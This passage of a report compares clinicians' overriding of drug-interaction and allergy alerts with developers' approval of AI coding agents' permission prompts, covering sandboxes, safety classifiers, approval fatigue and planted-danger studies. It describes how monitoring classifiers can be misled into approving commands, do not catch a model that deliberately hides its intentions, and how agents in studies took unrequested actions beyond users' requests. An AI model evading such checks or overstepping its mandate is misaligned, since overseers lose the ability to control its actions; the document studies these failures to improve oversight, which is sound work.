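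A hospital can also bar the filter from suppressing certain alerts, such as those on Phansalkar and colleagues' high-priority list. This would be simple and inexpensive, and it would protect patients from the most dangerous drug combinations whatever the model had learned. It would not help with pairs in the middle of the severity scale, where most alerts fall, and the ACE inhibitor alert would probably not have been on such a list.

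Silent testing means running a model on live orders without showing clinicians the results. Sheba ran MedAware this way for several months and switched it on only after its performance was acceptable. To test a filter silently, the hospital would keep showing every alert while the software recorded which ones it would have hidden, and reviewers would check a sample of those. The sample has to be large. If reviewers found no relevant alerts among 300 that would have been hidden, the true share could still be as high as 1%, which would be about 2,900 of the 294,871 alerts in the 2022 test. Silent testing also can't show whether physicians pay more attention to the remaining alerts once the others are gone, which is the reason for filtering.

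### A proposal to learn from disagreement

In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude propose keeping overrides as training data but interpreting them more carefully. They build on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An override can serve as a similar comparison, because the clinician preferred another action to the one the software recommended.

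The proposal distinguishes five reasons for an override: the clinician knows something about the patient that is missing from the record, disagrees after considering the same facts, lacks time, is following a clinic protocol, or lacks skill or confidence. Only real disagreement should directly change what the software recommends. Missing facts call for better data, and a lack of skill calls for support or training. The main example is a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start it because they have never done so, a simple model would treat the recommendation as poor and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias".

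Their remedy is to weight each choice by the clinician's estimated skill in that field. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is

P = σ(β × [R(*a*) − R(*r*)])

where R is the value of each action, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β rises with skill. If the alternative is better by one unit, a clinician with a β of 2 chooses it 88% of the time and one with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. The second clinician's choices are closer to a coin toss, so the model learns less from them. The software would also record what happened to the patient after each decision.

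Singh and colleagues have not yet published a validation, and several parts of the scheme look fragile. Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the software has to infer the reason from patterns. The model could rate a clinician who often rejects bad recommendations as unskilled, and then discount the responses that should correct it. The value R also depends on the clinic's payment contract, so the software might recommend different care for the same patient under a different contract. The method is designed for long-term care, where the software can follow a patient for months. Singh and colleagues describe interaction warnings as one-off events with little context, so their method is a poor fit for most of the overrides that hospitals have logged.

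### Evidence that the patient has tolerated the drug

A patient's record can show that an alert is unnecessary, regardless of how the physician responds to it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs.

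In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy, which is better evidence of tolerance because the record may be out of date or wrong. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

Prescribers overrode about 99% of alerts whether or not the patient had received the drug before, and 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. A model trained on these responses would have almost nothing to learn from, but the record of past doses separates the alerts into two groups that plausibly differ in risk. Prescribers told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless override reason, such as the default.

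Suppressing the alerts would hide some that prescribers accept. Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts in the year, and two thirds of these (718) were for patients who had received the drug before. Hiding the whole 70% would therefore remove one accepted alert for every 99 hidden. Nobody reviewed whether those 718 changes were necessary, and a prescriber who changes a drug that the patient tolerates may be giving up the better treatment.

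The more serious weakness is that a patient may have received a drug without tolerating it. Masud and colleagues assumed, without checking, that patients who had received an earlier dose had not reacted to it. Staff may never record a delayed rash, and some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in a patient who has tolerated them before. Masud and colleagues suggest safety filters that exempt such drugs from suppression, or a passive note that shows the earlier doses. Habitual overriding is also still a problem. If a patient received the drug after staff recorded the allergy, that may be only because someone overrode an earlier alert without reading it.

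Masud and colleagues think the approach could extend to interaction alerts, where it would remove many repeat alerts for renewed prescriptions. But a patient can stop tolerating a drug pair. Someone who has safely taken potassium with a potassium-sparing diuretic for two years may no longer be able to do so safely if their kidneys fail, so the filter would also have to check recent laboratory results.

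Commercial record systems are another obstacle. Masud and colleagues write that these systems let hospitals filter allergy alerts only by the type and severity of the reaction, so the filters cannot account for tolerance.

### Language models that read the notes

Masud and colleagues suggest that language models could search the notes for whether a patient reacted to an earlier dose, since this is often recorded only there. Notes also contain many of the facts that pair rules ignore. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared rule-based software with a system that uses a language model to check prescriptions. For risks that depend on the patient, such as poor kidney function or frailty in old age, the rules found none of the true problems and the new system found most of them. Hospitals rarely store these facts in fields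 that a rule can check.

A larger share of the new system's warnings were correct in every risk category, but a model can also create a new source of needless alerts. This one flagged ordinary saline as having no valid purpose because package inserts do not list dissolving drugs or flushing a line as treatments. Hospital staff use saline for both every day, so this error alone could interrupt them often.

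A prospective study gives less clear support. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, used a crossover design with 40 written cases from 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with a language model were right 61% of the time, and pharmacists alone 46%. The differences between the ways of working were not statistically significant (P = 0.38), so the gain could easily be due to chance. A later study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, cites the result as a significant improvement in detecting errors, which the accuracy figures do not support. Written cases also present the relevant facts in a few paragraphs, while in a real chart they may be buried in hundreds of pages.

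Other researchers have tested whether language models can find the interactions in a list of drugs. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, found that the models identified the interaction in 68% to 80% of cases with four to six drugs, and missed combinations that patients should avoid altogether in 24% to 30%. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, published in September 2026, compared ChatGPT-5 with the reference work UpToDate for intensive care patients. The model reported significantly more interactions, with lower specificity and only modest agreement. UpToDate is not definitive, so some of the extra interactions may have been real. But the researchers gave the model no information about individual patients, so it could not judge which interactions mattered.

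These tests measure how well language models find interacting drug pairs, which a lookup table already does well. A lookup never misses a pair on its list, and newer models that recall more pairs would mostly add alerts. It would make more sense for the knowledge base to find the pairs and the model to decide, from the notes, which of them apply to the patient. The model could still hide an important alert, so the protected list and silent testing would be as necessary as they are for a filter that learns from clicks.

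*Performance of large language models in prescription review* recommends that general-purpose models screen prescriptions for obvious errors of dose or route, while pharmacists review the complex and high-risk ones, check the model's output and make every final decision. This reduces pharmacists' work only if they spend less time on prescriptions that the model has passed. Missed errors would be hardest to notice in those prescriptions, because the pharmacist, like the nurse in San Francisco, would have a reason to assume that they were safe.

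## Approval prompts for AI agents: a comparison

Programmers who use AI coding agents also have to respond to frequent warnings. A coding agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a programming task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running commands on the programmer's computer. It may ask for permission before a step that could do damage. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have both relied on such prompts, and both companies published figures on them in 2026.

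### What sets off a prompt

Codex runs in a sandbox that enforces limits on which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) explains how these limits work on macOS, Linux and Windows. An approval prompt appears only when the agent needs to go beyond the limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the triggers, which include blocked network connections, edits outside the allowed folders and visits to new websites.

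Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits two files and then tries to download a software package. The sandbox blocks the connection, and a prompt shows the developer the command. The developer can allow or refuse it, and some agents also offer a "don't ask again" option. In clinical alert terms, the prompt is a soft stop, and approving the command corresponds to an override because the action goes ahead.

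Most prompts concern harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without a prompt. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, often for an ordinary network request.

### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise could mean that users had become less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or that different people were answering.

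Clinicians override about nine in ten drug-interaction alerts, which is similar to the rate at which users approve AI agents' permission prompts. Neither rate alone shows how well people judge risk. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Users approve plans less often, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. But a developer may reject a plan only to refine it, so this figure does not show that users are good at spotting danger.

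Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Many sort the prompts by severity themselves, and 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

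People who are careful in one task are not always careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents, but knowing about such problems evidently does not ensure careful review.

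Reviewers also approve more of an agent's finished code as they see more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which compares the same reviewers' approval rates over time, reports a rise of 9.1 percentage points for code from GitHub's Copilot, but warns against reading the differences between agents as causal. The reviewers may have stopped looking, or they may have learned that the code was usually good. The same two explanations are possible when physicians override an alert to renew a drug combination that a patient has tolerated.

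### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In an Anthropic study of how people review approval prompts, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

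Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. A classifier, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is close to what Ray and colleagues proposed as a measure of alert fatigue in hospitals, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. Part of the decline could be due to differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

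The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Salerno and colleagues interviewed several people who said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. But if developers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still catch only about 41%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the design is stronger than a count of clicks because every planted command had a known right answer.

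The residents in the Rotterdam simulation did far better than the testers, choosing the right action 76% of the time. But nearly half of the residents' alerts warranted changing the order, while the testers saw one dangerous request in a long series of routine ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an independent experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

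| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model allows routine actions and refers the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules beforehand (allow, ask or never) | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants. They had far fewer prompts to answer than participants who had to approve every action, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not test what happens after hundreds.

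People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little.

Some approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task did not require but many travellers would welcome. As with alert overrides, someone has to decide which approvals were mistakes. Here, an approval counted as a mistake if the person had not asked for the action, whether or not it did harm.

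The participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers for at least two reasons. Unrequested actions made up more than a third of the simulated day, and the prompts described each one in plain language, whereas prompts for coding agents usually show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt did not include enough information about what the command would do.

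### Limits, rules and classifiers

A sandbox removes a dangerous option, as hospital menus do when they no longer offer vincristine by spinal injection. The agent cannot reach certain files, so the developer has no prompts about them to answer, and the protection does not depend on anyone's attention. However, each new task may need another exception, and Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

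Rules about which actions need approval resemble alert tiering. In Claude Code's classifier mode, reading and searching files needs no check. Edits inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because programmers can restore earlier versions. Commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. Hospitals sort interactions mainly by severity, while this scheme also sorts actions by whether they can be undone, which is rarely possible once a patient has swallowed a drug.

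Some actions come close to a hard stop. For example, the classifier never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants that done has to do it without the classifier. The Philadelphia block delayed patients' treatment, but a blocked agent can often try something else. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing model denied 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

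A physician usually cannot switch off an interaction alert, but a developer can often switch off most approval prompts alone. Too many alerts make physicians click through them faster, while too many prompts can lead developers to turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Approval rates leave these users out because they no longer answer the prompts.

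The classifiers are the counterpart of learned filters. Anthropic's classifier checks the user's request and the agent's next action against written criteria. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. Among 10,000 real actions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In March, Anthropic described the mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, but the later experiment suggests that few people do.

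At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Only about one block in six would be correct, much like the alerts from the older software at Sheba, of which 16% were relevant. At Sheba, each false alarm reached a physician. Claude Code's false alarms are much easier to tolerate because software handles most of them. Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

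Filters that learn from users' clicks can also learn users' mistakes. OpenAI tested its reviewing model partly on requests that users had approved, and the model approved 99.1% of them. This test would have counted approving a harmful action as a success if the user had approved it too. OpenAI therefore also used invented cases with known answers, where the model refused 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's request. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that designers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

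Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled their classifier into approving some commands, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the explanations cannot sway it toward a bad decision. That gives the check some of the independence that was missing in San Francisco, but the agent and the classifier may still miss the same problems if they come from similar models.

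### Judging someone else's order

An interaction alert warns a physician about a decision they have just made, whereas a person who sees an approval prompt has to judge an action that software proposed. A physician who dismisses an alert unread has at least chosen the drug for some reason, but a command that a developer approves unread may run without anyone having judged it. The developer's position is closer to that of the San Francisco pharmacist or nurse, who had to judge an order that came from someone else.

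Physicians often override an alert because they know something about the patient that the rule ignores. Developers know what they asked for, but they may know less than the agent about what a command will do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The Rotterdam residents tended to defer to the software about unfamiliar drugs. A developer working in an unfamiliar programming language has a similar reason to defer, and the people in Yan's experiment had no technical training.

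*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes people with diabetes who accept or override insulin doses recommended by an AI system. They can compare each recommendation with their continuous glucose readings, how they feel and what they have just eaten. Few developers can check an AI agent's command so directly. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) tested soft stops for AI diagnoses in mental health and report that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. Their clinicians were simulated, and the program turned some weakly favoured overrides into acceptances, so the result is little evidence of how real psychologists would behave.

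Time pressure is probably worse for people using agents. Clinicians in the PocketScript study received about two alerts a week, while Anthropic estimates that users may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day when agents prompt them for approval. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of working faster. Physicians also lose time to alerts, but saving time is not usually why they prescribe.

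Accountability is clearer in hospitals, where the log ties each override to a licensed professional and a pharmacist often checks the order afterwards. A developer working alone with an agent may have no second reviewer. Organisations can assign responsibility themselves. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives "You land it, you own it" as the team's principle.

Developers are more likely than prescribers to learn the outcome of their decisions, at least for some mistakes. A broken program may fail within minutes, whereas a patient may bleed weeks later in another hospital. Wang's team aims for the least human review that does not increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo, a test that few hospitals could apply to their alerts. But a leaked password may go unnoticed for months, and a developer who approves recklessly and sees no harm learns that approving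 is safe.

### Whether the medical findings carry over

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites a clinical study of alert fatigue and suggests watching for a similar pattern with agents, in which people disagree with the software less and less often. It also draws on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so become less able to step in when the machines fail.

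If that argument is right, the evidence from medicine may be too reassuring. Physicians who receive alerts still do the prescribing, so they keep practising the skill they need to judge the alerts, but developers who leave the programming to agents may gradually lose the skill they need to judge approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen.

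*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two companies that use approval prompts, Perplexity and Anthropic, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes growing support for graduated oversight, in which operators choose different checks according to the length and stakes of a task. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and examines which requests should receive it, but its results come from modelling, not from observing people.

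Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. At Bayview, removing three quarters of the interaction alerts had no visible effect on how physicians answered other alerts, and Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. If people approve because they have learned that a certain kind of request is harmless, they may approve the rare harmful one even when rested. The published classifier figures measure how many prompts disappear, but not how well users answer the few that remain.

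There are still reasons to expect better results with AI agents than hospitals have had with alerts. Sandboxes remove the need for most approval prompts, many mistakes are reversible, and software can handle most false alarms. Developers can also test a safeguard by planting dangers, which would be hard to justify with real patients, and then change it for everyone. Anthropic made its classifier the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, five months after describing it, while American hospitals still had no standard set of high-priority alerts four years after experts published one. This speed is also a risk, because a mistake in a default reaches many users at once.

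European law relies heavily on the person overseeing the AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret, disregard or override its output, and to stop the system. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

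Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, but they approved six of every seven dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely cover whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and "canaries", known errors that an organisation plants to check whether its reviewers still catch them.
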